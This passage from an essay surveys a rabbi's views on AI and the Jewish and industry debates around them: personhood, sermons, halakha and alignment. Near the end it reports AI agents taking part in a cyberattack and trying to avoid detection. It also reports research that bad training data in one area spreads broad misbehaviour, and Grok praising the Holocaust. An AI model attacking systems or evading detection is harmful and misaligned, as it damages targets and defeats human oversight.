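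Kalman may have conceded too much, though. He himself mentioned AI tools that digitally undress people in photographs, which many governments were regulating even though the tools had already appeared. Kurtzer had opened the episode with another late rule. His son's high school had just banned phones from the building, many years after teenagers began carrying them, and Kurtzer wished it had done so earlier. Kalman had explained in *Sapir* why such rules can work: children mind less about not having a phone if nobody else in their class has one.

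He also told Kurtzer that he wanted schools, synagogues and workplaces to discuss which uses of AI they would accept, because people often learn how much they disagree only when they are in a room together. He was firmer with J., saying he wanted someone to make "a normative statement" about how people should and should not use AI. He added that people take time to agree on new values and that "nobody works as fast as tech companies".

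### Religion enters the AI industry's discussions

By the following spring Kalman thought the situation had changed. On 13 May 2026 he announced the return of his podcast, *Belief in the Future*, with a trailer called *There's been an earthquake. We're coming back*. In his introduction to the new season, he said that when he launched the show in 2024, journalists covered religion and technology much as they might cover a dog that plays chess, and were interested in robot monks because the monks were odd.

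In the introduction, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation published, Kalman wrote that religions had begun to organise around AI, mostly within the past year. Many denominations had set up formal working groups and conferences. They shared the same basic concerns, but their approaches differed widely because no two religions have the same structure.

He saw a second change among people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm. They had been warning about the technology for years, he said, but had only recently understood that they needed religious communities in their coalitions to change the culture or pass laws. Religious leaders still had moral authority, and their communities were places where people talked seriously about how to live. Kalman had been "in so many rooms" where everyone assumed religion belonged in the coalition.

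This is one participant's account, and he named no groups or laws. He had also told Mitelman four years earlier that people were looking to religious leaders less and less when deciding what to do. Both statements can be true, since a weakened clergy may still reach more people than a safety organisation can. But it is unclear from them how many votes the clergy would bring or how many people's habits they would change.

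AI companies were also seeking out religious thinkers, but for advice they could decline rather than the binding laws a safety coalition may want. In April 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant, an initiative based on the idea that AI developers can learn from religious communities. Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis told them that knowledge without a moral component could be very dangerous.

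Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also held its own meetings. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* (2026) describes a gathering of about 15 religious thinkers in late March. Participants said the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to train the model. No list of rules can cover every situation, so the company wanted to shape a general disposition to behave well, and religions have long experience of trying to form good character in people.

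That meeting was for Christians, but Kalman went to the next one, a two-day event in San Francisco in late April whose guests included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Muslims, Latter-day Saints, Confucians and Taoists. Anthropic held it in private, and he would not tell Jewish Insider much about it. He said the company "has found itself with huge amounts of power" and was trying to learn how to use it responsibly.

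Kalman wrote afterwards in Jello Menorah that he had arrived sceptical and left hopeful. The Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* includes an extract. He hoped for a "revolution" in which Silicon Valley would stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive" and start seeing it as a way to understand people.

Brian Green, the Catholic ethicist who later joined Kalman on his podcast, had a similar impression of the March talks. He rejected the charge of "ethics washing", which means using ethical talk to improve a company's image. Anthropic seemed sincere to him, and he said religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were pretending. But he recalled people at his session wondering what to do with what they had heard.

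Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, questioned whether sincerity was the right thing to look for. She suggested judging companies by whether they act ethically, whatever their intentions, and considering what their business model rewards. She was also uneasy about religious language in Silicon Valley, because it can encourage tribal loyalty and give leaders more power over their followers.

Her first point is relevant to Kalman's hope, which is based on what he saw in a closed meeting. Outsiders can't check his impression, but they could check whether Anthropic changed Claude's constitution or its own conduct because of something a guest said. Neither Scientific American nor Jewish Insider reported such a change.

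Alex Pascal runs the Berkman Klein Center, where Kalman is a fellow. He was more concerned about who makes the decisions. He told Jewish Insider that a few people were designing AI and deploying it to everyone else, and that he hoped faith leaders would tell the companies that so few people should not hold this power. He also said that building ever more powerful AI was a choice, and a moral one. Kalman had made a similar point in 2023, when he objected to describing AI as a project of all humanity.

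The San Francisco meeting weakens one part of what Kalman had conceded to Kurtzer. Claude had been on sale for years, but Anthropic can retrain it and rewrite its principles, whereas the maker of a gun or a printed book could not change it after selling it. Late religious advice can therefore still have an effect, if the company chooses to take it.

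## Kalman's positions on AI and those who disagree

A religious thinker's advice to an AI company depends partly on what the thinker believes an AI is. Kalman thinks some machines may deserve a degree of personhood, meaning that people may owe them some of the treatment they owe a human. Other rabbis and scholars who read the same Jewish sources disagree.

### Personhood and the image of God

Jews and Christians have both turned to Genesis 1:27, in which God makes humans in God's image, as machines acquire abilities that once seemed uniquely human. Kalman's (2024) essay for the Future of Life Institute, *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, contrasts two readings of the verse. He writes that the Southern Baptist Convention takes the image of God to raise biological humans, including embryos, above everything else, and therefore opposes abortion and IVF and denies personhood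 to any AI, however humanlike.

Kalman understands Jewish thought to consider both what a being is and how it acts. In this view, biological humans have infinite value, but that value is also tied to what people perceive as human, and borderline cases can have a degree of personhood. He thinks this approach underlies Judaism's complex position on abortion, and that it also means seriously considering "some level of personhood" for machines that present themselves as people.

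Kalman expects that giving machines a higher status for acting human would help protect people from being devalued, although the usual worry is that it would cheapen them. If people regard an AI as a mere thing, a person whose work it can match starts to look like the equal of a thing, but they have no reason to think less of that person if acting human raises the machine's status. He told Kurtzer that dehumanization was his main concern about AI, because its appeal is that it behaves like a person and nobody has to treat it as one.

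Much of his evidence comes from rabbinic stories about beings that are nearly human. The blog post *Judaism and personhood* (Opinion Dominion, 2022) quotes several examples from his Slate essay. Demons in rabbinic literature are mortal and make choices. An animal called "the man of the field" looks so human that its corpse receives some of the dignity of the human dead. Kalman considers the golem, an artificial man brought to life by mystical means, to be a person. The first being to be called a golem was Adam. Kalman adds that these beings have value because humans do, so they can never outrank humans.

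Kalman concedes that if behaviour counts towards value, people with disabilities that prevent them from speaking or reasoning as others do might seem to have less value. He answers that the Jewish approach combines biology and behaviour, though he admits that nobody has fully worked it out.

If being biologically human is enough for full value, and behaviour only adds value to other beings, disabled people can't lose any value. But this fits badly with Kalman's own example of abortion, because an embryo is also biologically human and would have full value, leaving no degrees of value to explain. If behaviour can instead lower a biological human's value, disabled people could again be judged to have less. Kalman could say that biological humanity begins at birth or at some other point, but he doesn't specify one in the essay.

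He has also relied on a legal source. "Humanity exists along a gradient," he told J., citing a 2003 essay on the halakhic definition of a human. He added that no single test, whether form, parentage or intelligence, settles who is human. The essay is almost certainly "Ma Adam Va-teda-ehu: Halakhic Criteria for Defining Human Beings", by John Loike and Rabbi Moshe Tendler, from volume 37 of the journal *Tradition*. Perlow, in *Defining the Human Species*, an article about apes with added human DNA, dates it to 2004 and draws three criteria from it:

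- A human formed inside, or was born from, a human.
- A human has moral intelligence, the ability to tell good from evil, which may include speech.
- A human can have children with another human.

Perlow first calls all three conditions necessary and then says that any one is enough. An AI could meet only the second, moral intelligence. No machine could be human if all three are necessary, but a machine with moral intelligence would be fully human if one is enough, which is more than Kalman asks for. The criteria support his claim that the boundary is complicated, but neither reading allows a being to be partly human. That idea has to come from other sources, such as the stories about demons and the man of the field.

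Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, had raised the question decades earlier. *Religion and the Robot* (1966) asks whether a dolphin as intelligent as a human would count as a "man", and lists human parentage first among the possible criteria. In a later article, *Human Identity*, Rosenfeld asked the same question about an intelligent being with neither human form nor human parents, "or even a computer".

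Mordechai Lightstone, a Chabad rabbi who founded Tech Tribe, a community for Jews in technology, thinks the answer is no. He told J. that only humans have a *neshama*, a soul, and that no future AI would be truly alive from the Torah's point of view. In Tech Tribe's *Children of Man, Children of G-d*, written in spring 2026, he responded to reports that Anthropic had asked Christian thinkers whether an AI could be a child of God. He argued that when people discuss a model's consciousness and spiritual growth, they risk reinforcing the language that makes it appear sentient.

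This is a serious problem for any view that gives weight to how a machine presents itself. A company could train one version of a chatbot to plead for its life and another to deny having feelings. Kalman would then have to explain why the first deserved more than the second, or why a company's design choice should determine what each deserves.

Lightstone also warns that people who attribute a soul to AI may turn it into an idol. He retells a rabbinic story about the Tower of Babel, whose builders wept when a brick fell but not when a worker did. Kalman also fears idolatry, but his concern is people treating AI as a god. He thinks this lets developers escape liability while the public is asked to trust opaque algorithms. He would rather people thought of AI as humanity's child, which would give its makers a lasting duty of care. He admits this idea also comes close to heresy, since it puts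 humans in God's position, but considers it much less dangerous.

The most detailed legal case against Kalman's views is a responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved 18 to 0 in June 2019, before ChatGPT was released. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) begins its discussion of the golem with a story from the Talmud. The sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Ze'era, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust.

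Centuries later Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the ten people required for certain prayers. He ruled that it could not, since Rabbi Ze'era would not have destroyed a golem that was useful in this way. He also argued that destroying it was not murder, because it had not formed inside a human. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, compared the golem to a beast in human form.

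These rulings count against Kalman's claim that the golem is a person, because rabbis who had to decide its legal status refused to include it. Emden relied partly on the golem's inability to speak, which is no longer an obstacle for machines, but Ashkenazi's requirement of human birth excludes every machine.

Nevins shares Kalman's concern about disability. He calls it "difficult and even dangerous" to define personhood precisely, because some people will always lack whatever ability the definition requires. He responds that people who cannot take responsibility for others still belong to a class of beings who can. Machines do not belong to that class, since they have no sense of self, obligation or guilt. He concludes that the distinction between humans and machines "demands our active defense".

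The dispute is over whether inner life or behaviour makes a being a person. Lightstone holds that only God gives souls, so nothing a machine does could change his mind. Nevins also denies that people can manufacture a soul, but he says that machines "currently" have no sense of self, which suggests that some of his reasons might not apply to future machines. Navon argues in *AI Personhood* that Jewish sources define a person by the presence of a human soul or, in modern terms, human-level consciousness. Kalman needs to show only that behaviour can justify some status even without consciousness, and the rabbinic stories support that better than the legal rulings do.

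Navon also asks how people should treat non-persons that look, act and speak like people. A good answer might give Kalman most of what he wants without granting AI personhood. The main duty his essay derives from AI's resemblance to a person is for developers to build and maintain their models with extreme care, which Nevins could accept. Kalman does not say whether a partial person could refuse work or be deleted by its owner, the cases in which his disagreement with Nevins would have practical effects.

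### Sermons written by humans

Kalman proposed to Kurtzer in October 2025 that a human being should write every word of a sermon, though rabbis could still use AI for research. He thinks AI writes sermons quite well, but he wants congregations to know that in this one setting they are dealing only with other people. He expects that assurance to become more valuable as machines take over other kinds of writing and speaking.

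The rule excludes even people who agree with Kalman. In 2023 Rabbi Josh Fixler of Houston built a "rabbi bot" to write and deliver his Rosh Hashanah sermon, and told J. he wanted to inspire people to reinvest in their humanity. The rule also fits Lightstone's view of machines better than Kalman's own, because it bars an AI from the pulpit for being a machine, however well it behaves.

Kurtzer agreed about sermons, since he thinks congregants care who is speaking. But he objected that prizing original writing creates a hierarchy between those who can do it and those who can't. He thought people had a moral reason to use AI because it narrows the gap between good writers and great ones. He added that a well-meaning rabbi might use AI to free up time for visiting the sick.

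Kalman replied that communities should work through such cases one at a time and decide what a sermon is for. If people come to hear from their own rabbi, the levelling objection is much weaker, because the rabbi doesn't have to write as well as anyone else. If they come for wisdom, Kurtzer has a point, and the rule favours rabbis who write well. The argument about visiting the sick is harder to answer, because a hospital visit is also a meeting between humans, and a rabbi with a sermon to write may have less time for it.

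Kalman said that recent surveys supported him, and that religion was among the areas where the public least wanted AI. He didn't name a survey, but he was probably thinking of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 66% said AI should not judge whether two people could fall in love, and 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about governing the country. By contrast, 74% accepted a role for it in weather forecasting.

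That supports his general claim, but advising someone about God is different from helping a rabbi write. A September 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers is more relevant. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that 44% approved of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% opposed it. This doesn't refute Kalman either, since "help" could include the research he allows, but it does suggest that many worshippers, at least among Protestants, would not insist on a ban.

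### Halakha and the search for a Jewish response

"There is no Jewish perspective on AI," Kalman told Kurtzer. He thought people wasted effort looking for the old text that most resembled the latest chatbot, when they should be deciding how to behave. He said that if a Jewish approach develops, it will come from what Jews do now, and they might be able to describe it in fifty years. In his Future of Life Institute essay, he had been more confident that Jewish ethics offered something distinctive, although he also denied there that a single Jewish perspective existed yet.

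He also doubts that halakha is the most useful frame for thinking about AI. He gave his reasons in March 2024 in a reply to Moshe Koppel, who directs DICTA, an Israeli lab that makes tools for studying Jewish texts. Koppel had predicted in Mosaic that AI would soon answer routine questions of Jewish law reliably, but that human authorities would keep the final say on delicate or novel ones. Koppel also thought Judaism could offer models of a purposeful life to people who lost their jobs to AI.

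In *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI*, Kalman (2024) objects that the people with the most power over AI don't consult rabbis. He says governments, large corporations and individuals such as Elon Musk will make the biggest decisions. He predicts that rabbis will rule on whether a family may feed a dead parent's writings into a chatbot so that the grandchildren can "speak" to it, but will ignore whether companies should sell such systems at all. He therefore asks Jewish leaders to try to influence the wider world by making some moral arguments without the language of halakha (Jewish law). He also wants them to settle basic attitudes before they make rules, and recommends doing this through aggadah, the parables and moral reflection in rabbinic literature.

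He still thinks religious communities are well placed to make rules. A person who limits their own use of a technology may suffer socially or professionally, companies resist acting against their financial interests, and governments are slow. A community can act quickly and serve as a model for others. In an extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026), he welcomes the "little experiments" that a small religion without a central authority can run.

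On *Scaling Laws* in August 2026, Kalman discussed kosher supervision as a possible model for certifying AI. A kosher agency inspects a manufacturer's ingredients and equipment, then lets it print the agency's symbol on the packaging. Shoppers who can't inspect the factory themselves can rely on the symbol. The comparison fits because people who use AI can't inspect the product either.

But kosher agencies enforce rules that their customers already accept, whereas Kalman says that Jews have no agreed moral direction on AI. In his reply to Koppel, he also uses the kosher laws as a warning, saying that they have no agreed purpose, unlike the Sabbath, which people understand to have a clear social value. An AI certifier could have the same problem. Its symbol would show that a company had followed the rules, but the public might still disagree about their purpose.

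Rabbi Max Hollander thinks Jews have spent too much time on the kind of question that Kalman puts first. In *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, Hollander (2026) complains that Jewish discussion has mostly been about what makes humans special and how institutions can use AI. He wants Jews to take up AI safety as they took up civil rights and climate change. He cites a July 2026 cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face, in which 1,200 OpenAI agents took part and tried to avoid detection.

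Kalman's work on personhood fits Hollander's description, but he had already asked for criticism of whole systems in his reply to Koppel. He and Hollander differ mainly about what comes first. Kalman wants to start with agreement on basic values, which by his own account takes a long time. A law against releasing dangerous models doesn't require that agreement, since people who disagree about whether an AI can be a person can still agree that it shouldn't attack other companies' computers.

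Some Haredi leaders want to keep AI out of their communities. The Skverer Hasidim banned it in 2023. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes a January 2026 meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where rabbis planned a communal fast and discussed removing AI from homes and schools. Pornography was one concern, but they also argued that Torah study requires *ameilut*, or toil, so having a machine do the work would defeat the purpose.

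Kalman starts from a similar idea, that Torah study is an end in itself, but reaches a different conclusion. He sees no point in using AI to finish a volume of Talmud twice as fast, but he hopes it can make study richer, perhaps through a digital Maimonides that answers questions. He expects students to use AI alongside the scrolls, books and screens already in the study hall, not in place of them. Whether he is right depends on how they use it, because a student who asks AI to explain a whole page, rather than one difficult Aramaic word, may have very little toil left.

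The Lakewood rabbis were also setting a communal rule while habits were still forming, as Kalman had urged other Jews to do. Their experience shows how hard that is. Other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and said AI had kosher uses. Louis Keene, a reporter for the Forward, told Byron that how strict a rule is doesn't matter if nobody follows it.

### Extinction and alignment

Kalman has said less about catastrophic risk than about personhood. He told Kurtzer that the next three years might bring anything from little change to everyone's death, but he was reporting the range other people discuss and gave no odds of his own. He mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, without endorsing or rejecting the argument. He said the uncertainty helps technology companies because the public can't picture what is coming. The harms he predicted himself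 were job losses, especially in entry-level and creative work, and the decline of skills such as writing.

When Kurtzer said that nobody had explained to him how AI would kill everyone, Kalman replied that people with a scenario in mind were keeping quiet because "the AIs are listening". That is a poor answer, because people do describe such dangers in public. Hollander reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, presented several to the UN Security Council in September 2026, including AI-assisted bioweapons and the loss of control over advanced models. Koppel had at least explained why he gave extinction less attention. He thought it was possible but considered misuse and mass unemployment more realistic dangers.

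Alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue the goals and values its makers intend. In his Future of Life Institute essay, Kalman compares it to God's trouble with humanity. In both cases, a creator fears that its creation will go astray because its "code" isn't clear enough. Kalman writes that developers call this the alignment problem and Jews call it "all of history". The Hebrew Bible is full of people who fail to do right long after receiving God's law at Sinai. He hopes the comparison will give believers some sympathy for God and give developers some fear.

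The comparison is a good argument against expecting any written set of principles to be enough, but it is less useful for thinking about extinction. The God of the Bible remains more powerful than the people who disobey, and can punish them or start again with Noah. People who worry about losing control of AI fear that its makers won't be able to do either.

Kalman made his one hopeful point while discussing antisemitism with Kurtzer, a few months after Grok, the chatbot on X, had praised the Holocaust and called itself "MechaHitler". He cited research from roughly a year before the conversation suggesting that a model trained on bad data in one area becomes bad in many others, so that it writes faulty code and is also misogynistic, racist and antisemitic. He took this as a sign that AI developers are working towards some general idea of the good. If so, efforts to make a model behave well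 should also reduce its antisemitism, even if the developers never think about Jews.

But the finding as he describes it is about how bad behaviour spreads, and it doesn't follow that good behaviour spreads as easily. The finding could equally be a reason for alarm, since a small amount of bad training data might do wide damage. Grok is an example of how little it can take, since Kalman recalls that a minor change to its code, telling it to take the internet more literally, was one of the things that turned it towards the Nazis.
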